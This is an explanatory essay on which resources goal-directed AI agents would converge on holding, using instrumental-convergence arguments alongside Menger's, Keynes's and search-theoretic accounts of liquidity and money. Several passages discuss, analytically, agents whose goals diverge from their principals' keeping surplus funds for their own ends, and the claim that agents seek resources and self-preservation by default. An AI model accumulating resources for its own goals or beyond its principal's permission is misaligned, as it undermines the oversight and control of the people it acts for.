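# Which Resources Would Goal-Directed AI Agents Converge on Holding?

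## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. Suppose one agent proves theorems for a mathematics department, another sells furniture for a retailer, and a third maps a coral reef for a marine institute. Each has done this month's work for less than expected and has a surplus worth $10,000 to keep until next month.

None of them knows exactly what next month will require. The theorem prover will probably need more time on computer chips, but it may also get stuck and have to pay a human specialist to look at a lemma. The furniture seller's customers may switch from sofas to desks. If a storm keeps the survey boat in harbour, the reef agent will spend the month cleaning up old sonar images instead of collecting new ones. What would each of them keep the $10,000 in? It could stay in a bank account or go on prepaid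 chip time or a database licence. The furniture seller could also spend it on refunds to unhappy customers, who might then leave better reviews.

People whose plans have nothing in common often solve this problem by keeping money, because they can easily exchange it later for whatever they turn out to want. Economists call this ease of exchange liquidity. It is an open question whether the same reasoning predicts what AI agents would accumulate. The answer bears on an older claim in AI safety, that agents with almost any goal will try to gain resources.

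### Agents, principals and goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents slightly more fully, as systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that behave in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. A language model that only answers questions hardly fits this description. It comes closer when somebody builds it into a larger system in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, the model draws up a plan, and software carries it out and feeds the results back so that the model can revise the plan. The three agents in the example are of this kind.

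Each of them also has a principal, the person or firm that an agent acts for. Here the principals are the department, the retailer and the institute.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. For the reef agent, a finished map is the final goal and a booking on the survey boat is an instrumental one. "Wants" is shorthand here and implies no feelings. An agent needs no special machinery to have an instrumental goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket because they needed one to get where they wanted to go, not because they have an inborn urge to buy tickets.

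An agent's final goal need not match what its principal wants. The department may want mathematics worth publishing while its agent, because of a mistake in training or instructions, tries to produce as many proofs as possible. Researchers call the task of preventing such mismatches the alignment problem. A mismatch matters for the $10,000 because an agent with a goal of its own might keep the surplus to pursue that goal.

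### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental goals. The two standard versions come from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives* (published February 2008), argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The transcript of a short talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which would try to acquire more space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) because these help with almost any goal, including chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that many intelligent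 agents will probably pursue certain instrumental goals because achieving them makes success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He dropped the word "drive", noting that most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. His list has five goals, which are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and resources. Other philosophers dispute parts of this picture, especially the idea that agents will seek power by default.

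Both versions treat "resources" as a single item. Omohundro's four examples are the basic inputs to physical work. Bostrom adds computing capacity, which a superintelligence (an AI that reasons far better than any human) could use to run faster or for longer. Neither list of resources includes money, permissions or reputation. Bostrom comes closest to discussing reputation under a different heading, in a passage on why an agent might change its own goals, where he says that potential partners may refuse a deal with an agent they cannot trust to keep its side.

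Bostrom did not need to divide the item because the main case in that paper is a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals. Such an agent could turn matter and energy into nearly anything it needed, so it would matter little which resource it started with. The three agents with $10,000 each are far less capable. A retailer's agent cannot turn a warehouse of sofas into desks by its own engineering. It has to find someone who will trade for the sofas, so it matters a great deal which resources it has kept.

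Splitting the item up also raises the standard of proof. Arbital notes that a claim as general as "agents will acquire resources" is fairly safe, because doing without any resources is rarely the best plan. A narrower claim, such as that agents will acquire resources by mining with pickaxes, is much easier to refute, since some other method may work better. The entry compares two plane tickets to San Francisco, one for $20,000 and one for $400. The $20,000 ticket gets the traveller there, but it is the wrong one to buy because the $400 ticket does too. Similarly, it would be easy to show that keeping a surplus as chip time helps with most goals, compared with having nothing. To show that agents would converge on chip time, one has to show that it is better than the other things they could have kept.

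### Money, compute, access and reputation

Four resources are worth comparing in this way, and all of them have familiar human counterparts.

A household keeps money in its current account for bills it cannot yet foresee. Compute is the computing capacity that AI systems run on, meaning chips or hours of chip time. Someone who rents a remote server overnight to render a wedding video is buying compute.

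Access is a permission or position, granted by someone else, that lets an agent use a system, a market or data, or take on a task. An office key card, for example, opens the door only while the employer keeps it active, and a stranger who buys it from the employee will probably get little use from it. Reputation is a record of past conduct that changes how others deal with its holder, like the reviews that bring a plumber new customers.

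An agent can put effort or money into getting more of any of these four resources now in the hope of being better placed later, so they compete for the same $10,000. It is not obvious that they belong on one list, though, because they are different kinds of things. A chip is a physical object, a key card's value depends on the employer's continued consent, and the plumber's reviews describe a particular plumber.

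### Holding, using, and holding for someone else

Using a resource is different from holding it. The theorem prover uses compute when it runs a search on rented chips, and it holds a claim on compute when it pays now for chip time that it may call on at any point next month. A resource can be extremely useful and still be a bad thing to hold, like fresh fish, which spoils. It can also be worth holding despite having almost no use except to be passed on, like a banknote. So the fact that AI agents consume enormous amounts of computing does not settle what they would choose to store.

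It also matters for whom an agent holds a resource. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, gives the example of two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for different users. One assistant gives way, and the other compensates it in a digital currency made for agents. The assistant that gave way can then spend this currency on another of its user's requests, perhaps one the user cares about more. It holds the currency between transactions entirely on its user's behalf. The proposal also allows such a currency to be exchanged for ordinary money or a compute budget.

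An agent with a final goal of its own might keep the same balance for the sake of that goal. The two cases could look identical from outside, but they call for different explanations. Suppose all three agents in the example leave their $10,000 in dollars. If they do so because three finance departments have a rule about unspent budgets, the pattern is very little evidence of what agents with different goals converge on. It would be stronger evidence if the agents had a free choice and still picked the same thing.

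### What an AI agent can hold in late 2026

An agent's principal can already give it a payment card with a spending limit, an allowance of chip time, a set of passwords, or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet. Any person or software with the wallet's key can move the coins in it. Some agents have wide discretion. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff.

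However, Luna cannot own the stock. Only a legal person, meaning someone or something that can have legal rights and duties, can own property in its own name. The usual rights of a legal person include owning property, opening a bank account and suing, according to Brakel (2026) in *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes legal personhood for AI. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not, at least under current US law, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a September commentary from AI Frontiers. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have gone further and passed laws ruling out AI personhood. These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights in those states to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood later.

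People and firms also bear legal responsibility for what AI systems do. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points to a 2025 California statute that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, such as that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Under US law, software can also bind its principal to a contract if its action is legally attributable to that principal, and Baker McKenzie notes that courts have some room to decide when it is. So when the furniture seller orders fifty desks, the retailer owns the desks and must pay for them.

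The closest thing to an exception is a proposal in Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies have their legal home. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) set out the plan in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*. Both have a stake in it, since Nay runs the company that leads the project and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. An "artificial intelligence company" would have an AI agent as its manager. The agent could direct the company to hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court. A single member, either a person or another entity, would back the company and keep it adequately funded. These companies could operate only within a supervised 30-month trial, and they could not do banking. Quinn reported that on 19 November 2026 the plan was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the state legislature.

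Even under this plan, the company would be the owner and the agent would only direct it. But Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that such a company would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation. Whoever is right about the law, predicting behaviour depends on control. Here, an agent holds a resource if it can keep it for later and decide what to use it on or exchange it for, regardless of who has legal title. By that standard Luna may hold quite a lot, but only for as long as its principal allows, and an agent that can foresee this may choose differently from an owner.

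### Two questions

One question is what agents with different final goals would choose to hold. They might all settle on money, or on one of the other three resources, or each might keep whatever suits its own work. Some legal proposals already assume part of an answer. The AI Frontiers commentary suggests that an agent with goals of its own would need "money, compute, or other resources", so penalties on its assets could give it a reason to obey the law. Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI system would work as a fine does on a person, but says nobody yet knows whether it would. The two views differ partly on what an agent would mind losing.

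The other question is whether ease of exchange, the economic reason for holding money, also explains instrumental convergence. An answer about the three agents would not settle this, because they live among people and firms who will trade with them. The superintelligence in Bostrom's main case has no rivals and may have nobody to trade with, yet Bostrom still expects it to keep gathering resources without limit under an extremely wide range of final goals.

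## What liquidity is and why it has value

Suppose the furniture seller spends its $10,000 on sofas and learns the next morning that its customers want desks. The sofas are in the same condition as when the seller bought them at the going price, but it almost certainly can't resell them for $10,000 that day.

Carl Menger's *On the Origins of Money* (1892) starts from the fact that someone who buys a coat, a book or a painting and immediately tries to sell it in the same market will not get back what they paid. Menger, an Austrian economist, thought that people could easily check this for themselves, but that other economists had largely overlooked it. They tended to assume that goods exchange for each other in fixed proportions, so that anyone holding one good can swap it at will for the equivalent amount of another.

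At any moment a good has two prices, a higher one at which people can buy it and a lower one at which they can sell it immediately. The gap varies a great deal. In Menger's examples, a trader selling corn or cotton on an organised market loses at most a few pence on the whole sum. A trader with a large quantity of silk has to take a considerable percentage off the price. Someone who must get rid of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings on a particular day loses far more.

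### Saleableness

Menger used the word "saleableness" for a property that corn has and Sanskrit writings lack. A good is more saleable the more easily its owner can sell it, at any convenient time, at or near the current buying price. This is what economists now usually mean by an asset's liquidity. A small gap between an asset's buying and selling prices is normally a sign that it is liquid.

If the definition left out price, nearly everything would be equally saleable, because a desperate owner can sell most things by asking little enough. It also needs the phrase about time, because an owner who can wait for the right astronomer may eventually get full value for a telescope. Quantity matters too. The furniture seller could probably sell one sofa at the normal price within a week, but it could not sell forty by tonight. Calling sofas illiquid is therefore a claim about how many can be sold,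 how soon, and at what loss.

Measuring liquidity with a single number can be misleading. *Liquidity Preference and Information* (Kapur 2010) discusses a measure that the economists Lippman and McCall proposed in 1986, which is the expected time to sell an asset when the owner sells it in the best way. If looking for buyers becomes more expensive, the owner will settle for a lower offer, so the asset sells sooner and counts as more liquid, even though the owner has done worse. John Maynard Keynes's 1930 definition avoids this problem by calling one asset more liquid than another if it is "more certainly realisable at short notice without loss". But this definition combines several attributes, so it cannot always rank two assets, as the economist John Hicks pointed out. One may sell faster while the other sells with less loss. For some pairs, there is probably no fact about which is more liquid.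 Other pairs are easy to rank, such as banknotes and surgical instruments, because banknotes are better on every attribute.

Menger also listed the causes of saleableness, which makes it possible to assess an unfamiliar asset before anyone has tried to sell it. A good is easier to sell if many people still want it, want it badly, and have the money to pay for it, and if the amount on offer is small compared with the unmet demand. Owners can sell a divisible good in whatever amounts customers need, and they can carry a durable good from one market day to the next, provided that storing and moving it costs little. An organised exchange with speculators who buy in order to resell gives an owner someone to sell to even when no user is looking. Law and custom can make a good harder to sell by restricting who may trade or use it.

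Sofas do fairly badly on this list. Most households want one eventually, but few want one today, nobody wants half of one, and unsold sofas cost money to store. Precious metals do very well, and Menger thought their saleableness explained why so many societies came to use them as money. But a single obstacle can make an otherwise saleable good hard to sell. Leftover prescription pills are small, durable and easy to divide, and plenty of people would pay for them, but a patient who sells them usually breaks the law.

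Having to sell can itself make it harder to get a good price. Menger describes the owner of a stock of surgical instruments who suddenly has to raise cash for creditors and gets a price that depends largely on accident. Kapur adds that houses are illiquid partly because a slump tends to hit owners and potential buyers together, so prices are low just when many owners need to sell. AI agents could face a similar problem if thousands of them ran on the same model and all concluded in the same week that they were holding too much of the same asset.

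Liquidity also varies with the holder. A cheque is nearly as good as cash to someone with a bank account, but inconvenient for someone without one. An AI agent can use an account only if a person or firm lets it, so the things it can easily exchange may differ from those its principal can.

### Versatility, durability and interchangeable units

People often confuse liquidity with other properties that make a thing good to have. The most important one here is versatility, the number of purposes a thing serves when its holder uses it directly. Agents with different goals might want the same resource because it is liquid or because it is versatile, and these two reasons lead to different predictions.

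A government bond is liquid without being versatile. Its owner can sell it within minutes at close to the quoted price, but apart from the interest, its only value to them is what they can exchange it for. A general skill such as clear writing is versatile but illiquid. It helps in a very wide range of jobs, but its owner cannot transfer it to a buyer. They can rent it out by selling hours of work, but they cannot sell the next twenty years of its use for cash today.

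Durability makes a good easier to sell later, but a durable good can still be hard to sell. Menger's astronomical instruments could last for decades and still have hardly any buyers. Cut tulips are liquid, but only for a few days. A grower can sell a vanload in minutes at a wholesale flower auction, but the tulips are worthless by the end of the following week, so they are a poor thing to keep until next month.

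Units of a resource are interchangeable when it doesn't matter which ones you get, as when a borrower repays you in banknotes. This helps trade because buyers need not inspect each unit, but liquidity neither requires interchangeability nor follows from it. Airline loyalty points are perfectly interchangeable with one another, yet most schemes forbid members to sell them. Menger lists cattle among the things people have used as a medium of exchange, although no two cows are the same.

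### Why flexibility is worth paying for

Liquidity is useful to a holder that may change its plans. If the furniture seller knew that it would sell exactly those forty sofas, it would not matter how badly they resell.

Economists describe this more generally in terms of menus. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of someone who does not yet know whether they will want salad or steak for dinner. They may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only salad or one that serves only steak, although they will eat just one dish. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, analyzes such preferences, in which a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and two menus together can be strictly better than either alone. For someone certain to want steak, adding salad to a menu that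 already has steak would not make it any better.

Kreps proved that such a person chooses as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. The theorem needs one more consistency condition, which is that if adding some dishes to a menu is worth nothing, adding them to a larger menu is worth nothing either. Given that, one can write the value of a menu A as

V(A) = the sum, over possible future states s, of the highest u(x, s) for any x in A,

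where u(x, s) is how good item x turns out to be in state s. Suppose there are two equally likely moods. In each, the dish that suits the mood is worth 10 and the other dish is worth 4. A salad-only restaurant is worth 7 on average, and so is a steak-only one. A restaurant with both is worth 10, since the diner will always get the right dish. The diner should be willing to give up as much as 3 to keep both options open.

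An AI agent with a fixed final goal can still have a preference for flexibility, because changing needs work the same way as changing tastes in Kreps's mathematics. The reef agent wants a finished map in any weather, but the weather determines whether boat time or help with old sonar images will be more useful to it next month.

An agent will value liquidity for its flexibility only if it foresees that its needs may change. Ahn and Sarver extend the theory to cases where people's later choices reveal possibilities they had ignored when they picked the menu. An agent that has never considered a storm will give up nothing to be able to cope with one. So an agent with uncertain needs can keep too little in reserve if it does not recognize how uncertain they are.

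A sum of money is a kind of menu, containing everything its holder could buy with it. Whatever the holder spends today shrinks tomorrow's menu. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* (Krishna and Sadowski, 2014) extends Kreps's approach to decisions of this sort, in which someone divides their resources between now and later while their tastes keep changing.

Kapur defines one position as more liquid than another if it leaves open every later choice that the other does, and some more. Cash that an investor can still put into any project is more liquid than money already sunk in one project. This definition captures why people value liquidity, but it is a little broader than Menger's idea, because a general skill also leaves many later choices open even though nobody can buy it. It is probably best to treat flexibility as what is worth having, and liquidity and versatility as different ways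 to get it.

### A worked example

To illustrate the value of a liquid asset, suppose an agent has 100 to spend. It can buy an input now, before knowing whether it will need it, or hold a liquid asset and wait. If it does need the input, buying early makes it worth 110, perhaps because the agent can start work sooner. If it buys the input and doesn't need it, it can resell it for 60. If it waits, it can later buy 98 worth of anything, after losing 2 to fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

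Call the chance of needing the input p. Buying early is then worth, on average,

110p + 60(1 − p) = 60 + 50p.

This is more than 98 only if p is greater than 38/50, or 76%. So an agent that thinks it has a two-in-three chance of needing the input should still hold the liquid asset, even though the input is what it is most likely to need.

Comparing the two possible mistakes gives the same result. The agent loses 12 if it waits and turns out to need the input, and 38 if it buys and turns out not to need it. Because the second loss is about three times as large, the agent should buy only if it is at least about three times as likely to need the input as not. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) applies the same logic to firms considering investments they cannot undo. Such a firm should invest only when it would lose more by delaying than it expects to gain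 from further information.

Splitting the money between inputs does not solve the problem. Suppose there are two possible inputs, each with a 50% chance of being the right one, and the agent buys half the amount it would need of each. It will end up with half of what it needs, worth 55, and will resell the other input for 30. The total is a certain 85, still well short of 98. The example compares averages, so an agent that disliked bad outcomes would want to be more than 76% sure before it risked ending up with 60.

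The threshold depends heavily on the resale price. If the unwanted input resold for 90, buying early would pay whenever p was above 40%. If it had no resale value, p would have to be above 89%. So an agent does not have to hold only money to stay flexible, because it loses little by buying the wrong input if it can easily resell it.

Versatility instead raises p, because the agent is more likely to need an input that is useful for many kinds of work. With a 95% chance of being needed and a resale price of 60, such an input is worth 107.5 on average, well above the value of the liquid asset. Even with no resale value, it is worth 104.5. These numbers are invented, but they show that a sufficiently versatile resource can be better to hold than a liquid one, even if nobody will ever buy it.

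### Agents that know what they need

At p = 100%, buying early gives 110 and waiting gives 98, so holding the liquid asset leaves the agent 12 worse off. If the agent is certain it will not need this input, it presumably knows what it will need instead and should buy that. An agent that is certain of its needs therefore doesn't have this reason to hold liquid assets.

Liquidity gives agents with different goals a reason to hold the same thing only to the extent that each is unsure what it will need. If all three agents with $10,000 were certain what they would need next month, the theorem prover would buy chip time, the furniture seller would buy desks and the reef agent would book the boat, so their holdings would have nothing in common.

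An agent that is certain about the future can still have other reasons to hold money. The reef agent may know that it owes the boat's crew $3,000 on the first of next month and that the crew will not accept sonar images as payment. But a deposit locked until that date would serve just as well, so the agent is not holding the money to be able to change its mind.

For liquidity to have value, the agent must be uncertain about what it will need and expect to learn more before it has to choose. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to the amount of information an agent expects to receive, and use this to build a simple model of the demand for money. In the case with two equally likely inputs, suppose the agent must order next month without having learned which one it needs. Holding money until then doesn't help, because the agent will have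 no new information to use. Half the time it will get the right input, worth 98, and half the time it will get the wrong one and resell it for about 59. That averages about 78, compared with 85 for guessing now.

Kapur proves a general result for an investor who can either keep cash or commit irreversibly to one of several projects. Expecting better information does not change the value of committing now, because the investor could not act on the information after committing. It cannot lower the value of keeping cash, and it raises that value if some piece of news would change which project the investor picks.

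It is hard to say whether this makes very capable AI agents more or less inclined to hold liquid assets. An agent that learns quickly during the month benefits more from being able to switch. But one that is very good at forecasting has less left to learn, so it can commit earlier. Better forecasting could therefore make agents' holdings less similar, because each would buy the particular things it correctly expects to need.

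The kind of uncertainty also matters. Nishimura and Ozaki (2014), in *Liquidity Preference and Knightian Uncertainty*, study a fund manager who sees a possible return each period and can either invest irreversibly or keep cash and wait. The manager does best by investing only if the return is above some cut-off. They first make the returns riskier by spreading them more widely around the same average. This raises the cut-off, so the manager holds more cash. Wider variation benefits a manager who can turn down low returns. If next month's return will be either 0% or 10% instead of either 4% or 6%, the manager can invest at 10% and wait at 0%.

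Then they consider a manager who does not know the odds and judges each plan by the least favourable odds that seem possible. When the range of possible odds widens, this manager lowers the cut-off and holds less cash, because a current offer has a known return while waiting now looks worse. So more uncertainty increases demand for liquidity among agents that put definite probabilities on the future, but it may reduce demand among agents that always plan for the worst case.

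An agent can also cope with surprises without holding a reserve, if somebody will provide funds when it needs them. For example, if the retailer always tops up the furniture seller's budget within the hour, the furniture seller has little need to save for next month. In *Illiquidity and All Its Friends*, Jean Tirole (2011) distinguishes market liquidity, which is what a firm can raise by selling its assets, from funding liquidity, which is what it can raise by borrowing or in other ways that add to its liabilities. He does not consider the line sharp, since some deals involve both.

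### Keynes's sum

The worked example compares one input with one liquid asset. Comparing money, compute, access and reputation requires a measure that covers all the ways in which a holding can pay off. Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), provides one in chapter 17. The return that an owner expects from holding an asset for some period is

q − c + l + a.

The first term, q, is the yield from use, meaning what the asset produces or the services it provides. For example, a house provides shelter and a machine makes parts.

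The carrying cost, c, is what the owner loses as time passes, whether or not they use the asset. It includes storage, spoilage and insurance.

Keynes calls l the liquidity premium, the amount people would pay for the convenience or security of being able to dispose of an asset during the period, leaving aside its yield and carrying cost. They may have nothing to show for it at the end of the period, just as a homeowner has nothing to show for a year of fire insurance if the house did not burn down. In the worked example, an agent with a 50% chance of needing the input gets 85 from buying early and 98 from waiting. It would give up as much as 13 to be able to wait, which is roughly what l is meant to capture.

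The last term, a, is the expected change in the asset's price. Keynes first measures the other three terms in units of the asset itself, so that the return on wheat is in wheat. He then adds a to convert the returns into money, which lets him compare different assets.

Keynes's own figures for wheat show how this works. Suppose 100 quarters of wheat (a quarter is an old measure of grain) cost £100 today and £107 for delivery in a year, while money earns 5% interest. Someone who lends £100 will have £105 in a year, enough to buy about 98 quarters at the price agreed now. Since 100 quarters today are worth about 98 in a year, wheat's return measured in wheat is about minus 2%. Adding the 7% rise in its price gives about 5%, the same as the return on money. Keynes thought the same happens across assets in general, because owners move their wealth towards whatever has the highest total, and prices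 shift until the totals are equal.

A single agent often does have a choice to make. Suppose the furniture seller could spend its $10,000 on a used delivery van and keep it for a year. The van would save $1,500 in hire charges, cost $600 to insure and park, and lose $800 in resale value. The seller would gain $100, or 1%, plus a small liquidity premium because used vans are not too hard to sell. If the seller kept the $10,000 as cash, q, c and a would all be about zero, and the entire return would be the liquidity premium, l. The seller should keep the cash if being able to spend it on anything is worth over $100 a year more to it than being able to resell the van.

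A theorem prover would work out a very different total for the van, because it has nothing to deliver. Most of the disagreement between agents with different goals comes from q, the yield from use. They would roughly agree about the van's parking costs and its future price. Cash has no yield from use for any of them, so their goals would lead them to value it differently only insofar as some goals involve more surprises and so make l larger. This seems to be the main reason to expect them to agree more about money than about vans.

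In Keynes's account, money is peculiar only in that its liquidity premium is high compared with its carrying cost. Kiyotaki and Moore (2019), in *Liquidity, Business Cycles, and Monetary Policy*, likewise build a model in which money has no special function, and people hold it because other assets are harder to resell. How one asset comes to be accepted by nearly everyone is a separate question. But if money is only an asset with a high total of yield and liquidity premium, minus carrying cost, then another asset could in principle replace it for AI agents.

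The liquidity premium is the hardest of the four terms to define. Keynes says there is no absolute standard of liquidity, and that what contributes to it depends on social practices and institutions. For example, employers and lenders fix wages and debts in money, which makes money convenient to hold for anyone who will have to pay them. An agent that had to pay its bills in chip time would have a similar reason to hold chip time.

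Keynes also suggests that land once had a high liquidity premium in some societies, even though it is slow to sell. His evidence is that mortgage interest was often higher than what the land would probably earn from farming. This evidence is rather weak, since lenders might have charged high rates because they feared default or had few competitors, and Keynes admits that the effect is hard to measure.

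The total can also change with the amount an agent already holds. A modest stock of wheat is useful to a baker, but beyond some point more wheat only adds storage costs. Keynes thought the premium on money falls much more slowly as people hold more of it, largely because its carrying costs are low. So two resources that are equally attractive for the first $10,000 may not be for the next million.

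### When a thing cannot be sold

Some things have no resale market, either because nobody can physically transfer them or because a rule forbids it. For these, l is zero, at least if it counts only the convenience of being able to exchange the thing. The expected price change also drops out, leaving only q − c, because the holder could not collect a gain even if outsiders would pay more next year.

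Keynes's total is a return on top of the asset itself, which the owner still has at the end. After a year, the furniture seller owns a van that it could sell for $9,200. Suppose the reef agent instead pays $10,000 for a one-year licence to a sonar database, and the contract forbids it to transfer the licence. At the end of the year it has nothing left, so it breaks even only if the database has saved it $10,000. If the database saves it $12,000, the licence was a good buy. But if the institute cancels the project in February, the agent cannot recover any of the money by selling the remaining ten months.

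Something that cannot be sold may still give its holder some flexibility. Keynes describes an imaginary economy without money, in which owners compare machines by how many different goods they can help to make, how steady the value of those goods is, and how quickly a machine's output recovers the wealth tied up in it. Skills can be compared in the same way. A plumber cannot sell the ability to fix boilers, but can use it to earn fees within a week and spend them on anything. A mathematician who needs three years to finish a proof has to wait much longer. This sort of flexibility belongs under q, as a yield the holder can get in many different circumstances, and l should be kept for ease of exchange. Otherwise versatile things would get credit for the same advantage twice.

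A ban on resale also prevents a thing from having a market value that different agents share. The theorem prover has no use for sonar images, so a licence it cannot resell is worth nothing to it. If the contract allowed resale, the theorem prover would have a reason to accept the licence as payment for work, because it could sell the licence to an agent that maps reefs.

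## How separate traders settle on one asset

An AI agent that proves theorems has no use for a sonar licence, so it should accept one as payment only if it expects to trade it later to another agent, such as one that maps reefs. Other agents face the same question about whatever they are offered. Because each trader's best choice depends on what the others will accept, traders with different wants may not settle on the same asset, or on any asset.

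### The missing double coincidence of wants

Suppose the theorem prover has spare chip time and needs desks for its department. The furniture seller has desks and needs underwater photographs for a catalogue. The reef agent has photographs and needs chip time. All three would gain if each gave what it has to the one that needs it, but no two of them can barter. Barter between two traders requires what economists, following William Stanley Jevons, call a double coincidence of wants, in which each wants what the other has.

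Menger used a similar three-way case and thought the exchange would usually not happen under pure barter. Other cases are even harder, such as when a trader has one large, indivisible good and wants several small goods from different people.

The difficulty arises because people trade in pairs. Rupert, Schindler and colleagues point out in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* that three such traders could solve it by meeting in one place and producing for one another. Software could probably find many more of these circles than villagers at a market. But someone has to find each circle, and everyone in it has to deliver. If everyone accepts the same asset, a trader only has to deal with one other trader at a time.

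### Menger's feedback

In Menger's account, nobody has to agree on such an asset or even foresee it. Someone comes to market with goods that few people want and cannot swap them directly for what they need. They exchange the goods for something else that they don't need but can sell more easily, which brings them closer to getting what they came for.

Suppose 20 of 100 stallholders want salt for their own food and only two want telescopes. An astronomer selling a telescope should accept salt for it, even with plenty of salt at home, because ten times as many people will take salt in trade. If nine other owners of hard-to-sell goods do the same, 30 stallholders will accept salt, and the next trader will have a better reason to take it than the astronomer had. Each person who accepts salt to trade it again makes it easier for everyone else to trade.

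Menger thought this habit spread by imitation. A few perceptive traders would see the advantage first, and others would copy them after watching them do well. The first traders did not have to wait for others to copy them, because some people already wanted the good for its own sake.

Once nearly everyone accepts a good, its advantage grows further. A trader with money can buy anything in the market straight away, while a trader with telescopes has to sell them first. That gives owners of other goods a stronger reason to sell them for money first. Menger thought the difference in saleableness between salt and telescopes grew from one of degree into almost a difference in kind.

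This account is informal and gives no threshold for how much easier to sell a good must be before a trader should accept the drawbacks of holding something they don't want.

### Three traders and three goods

*On Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1989) presents a model for calculating this. *Learning to Speculate* (Duffy, 2000) sets out the model's main version, which has equal numbers of three types of trader. The original identifies the traders and goods by number, but this section uses names to make the trades easier to follow.

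| Trader | Makes | Wants | Cost of storing own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller (type 1) | Flour (good 2) | Tea (good 1) | c2 |
| Cheesemaker (type 2) | Cheese (good 3) | Flour (good 2) | c3 |
| Tea grower (type 3) | Tea (good 1) | Cheese (good 3) | c1 |

Each trader can store one unit of one good at a time. In every period, traders meet in random pairs and swap goods if both agree. A trader who gets the good they want consumes it at once, gains utility u, and makes another unit of their own product. Everyone then pays a storage cost for the good they are holding. The costs for the three goods are c1 < c2 < c3, with tea the lowest and cheese the highest. Traders value a gain in the next period at β times the same gain now, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1.

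If everyone holds their own product, no pair has a double coincidence of wants, so somebody has to accept a good they don't want. Fundamental trading means accepting such a good only if it is cheaper to store than the one the trader already has. For example, if tea is cheaper to store than cheese, a cheesemaker can trade cheese for tea they will never drink, then later swap the tea for a miller's flour, which gives both of them what they want. The tea has served as a medium of exchange, a good people accept in order to trade it on.

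Speculative trading means accepting a good that costs more to store because it is easier to trade on. Only millers might want to do this. When a miller with flour meets a cheesemaker with cheese, the cheesemaker wants the flour, but the miller wants tea and has no use for cheese. However, one trader in three is a tea grower, and any tea grower will give tea for cheese. Tea growers refuse flour because it costs more to store than tea, so a miller who keeps the flour can get tea only from a cheesemaker who happens to be holding some.

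If all the millers refuse cheese, half of the cheesemakers hold tea at any time. A miller's chance of getting tea in a given period is then 1/3 with cheese and 1/6 with flour. Switching to cheese would add 1/6 to the chance of gaining u next period, at an extra storage cost of c3 − c2. Millers therefore stick to fundamental trading if

c3 − c2 > (1/6)βu.

The advantage of cheese is slightly smaller if all the millers accept it. Some millers are now carrying cheese, so a cheesemaker with tea takes longer to find one with flour. As a result, about 59% of cheesemakers hold tea instead of 50%, which improves a miller's chance of getting tea for flour. Cheese now adds only (√2 − 1)/3, or about 0.138, to the miller's chance. So all the millers will speculate if

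c3 − c2 < ((√2 − 1)/3)βu.

Suppose tea is worth 100 to a miller and the discount factor is 0.9. The two thresholds are then about 12.4 and 15. All the millers accept cheese if it costs 10 more than flour to store, and all refuse it if it costs 20 more. Neither good has any yield from use for a miller, so only the carrying cost and liquidity premium in Keynes's sum from the last section matter. Cheese's liquidity premium over flour is worth about 12 to 15 a period, so cheese can become a medium of exchange even though it is the most expensive of the three goods to store, as long as the difference in storage costs is small.

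Between the thresholds, the millers cannot all do the same thing. At a difference of 13.5, a miller would gain by accepting cheese if the other millers refused it, and by refusing it if they accepted. Kehoe and Kiyotaki (1991), in *More on Money as a Medium of Exchange*, proved that a steady state always exists if traders can also use a mixed strategy, accepting a good some of the time. But Bonetto and Iacopetta (2018), in *A Dynamic Analysis of Nash Equilibria in Search Models with Fiat Money*, cite a proof by Renero that no equilibrium path starting from other conditions converges to such a mixed steady state.

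Convergence in this model is only partial. Under fundamental trading, half of all traders hold tea at any time, but two-thirds of those are tea growers holding their own crop. Only the cheesemakers store tea in order to exchange it. Millers never store it because they drink it as soon as they get it. So the model shows how traders with completely different wants can come to accept the same good, but not all of them hold it in reserve.

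### A token with no use of its own

Banknotes are a harder case than tea because nobody can consume them. *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) models money as a medium of exchange in a simpler setting. Rupert and colleagues, including Wright, explain a general version with a token that has no use of its own.

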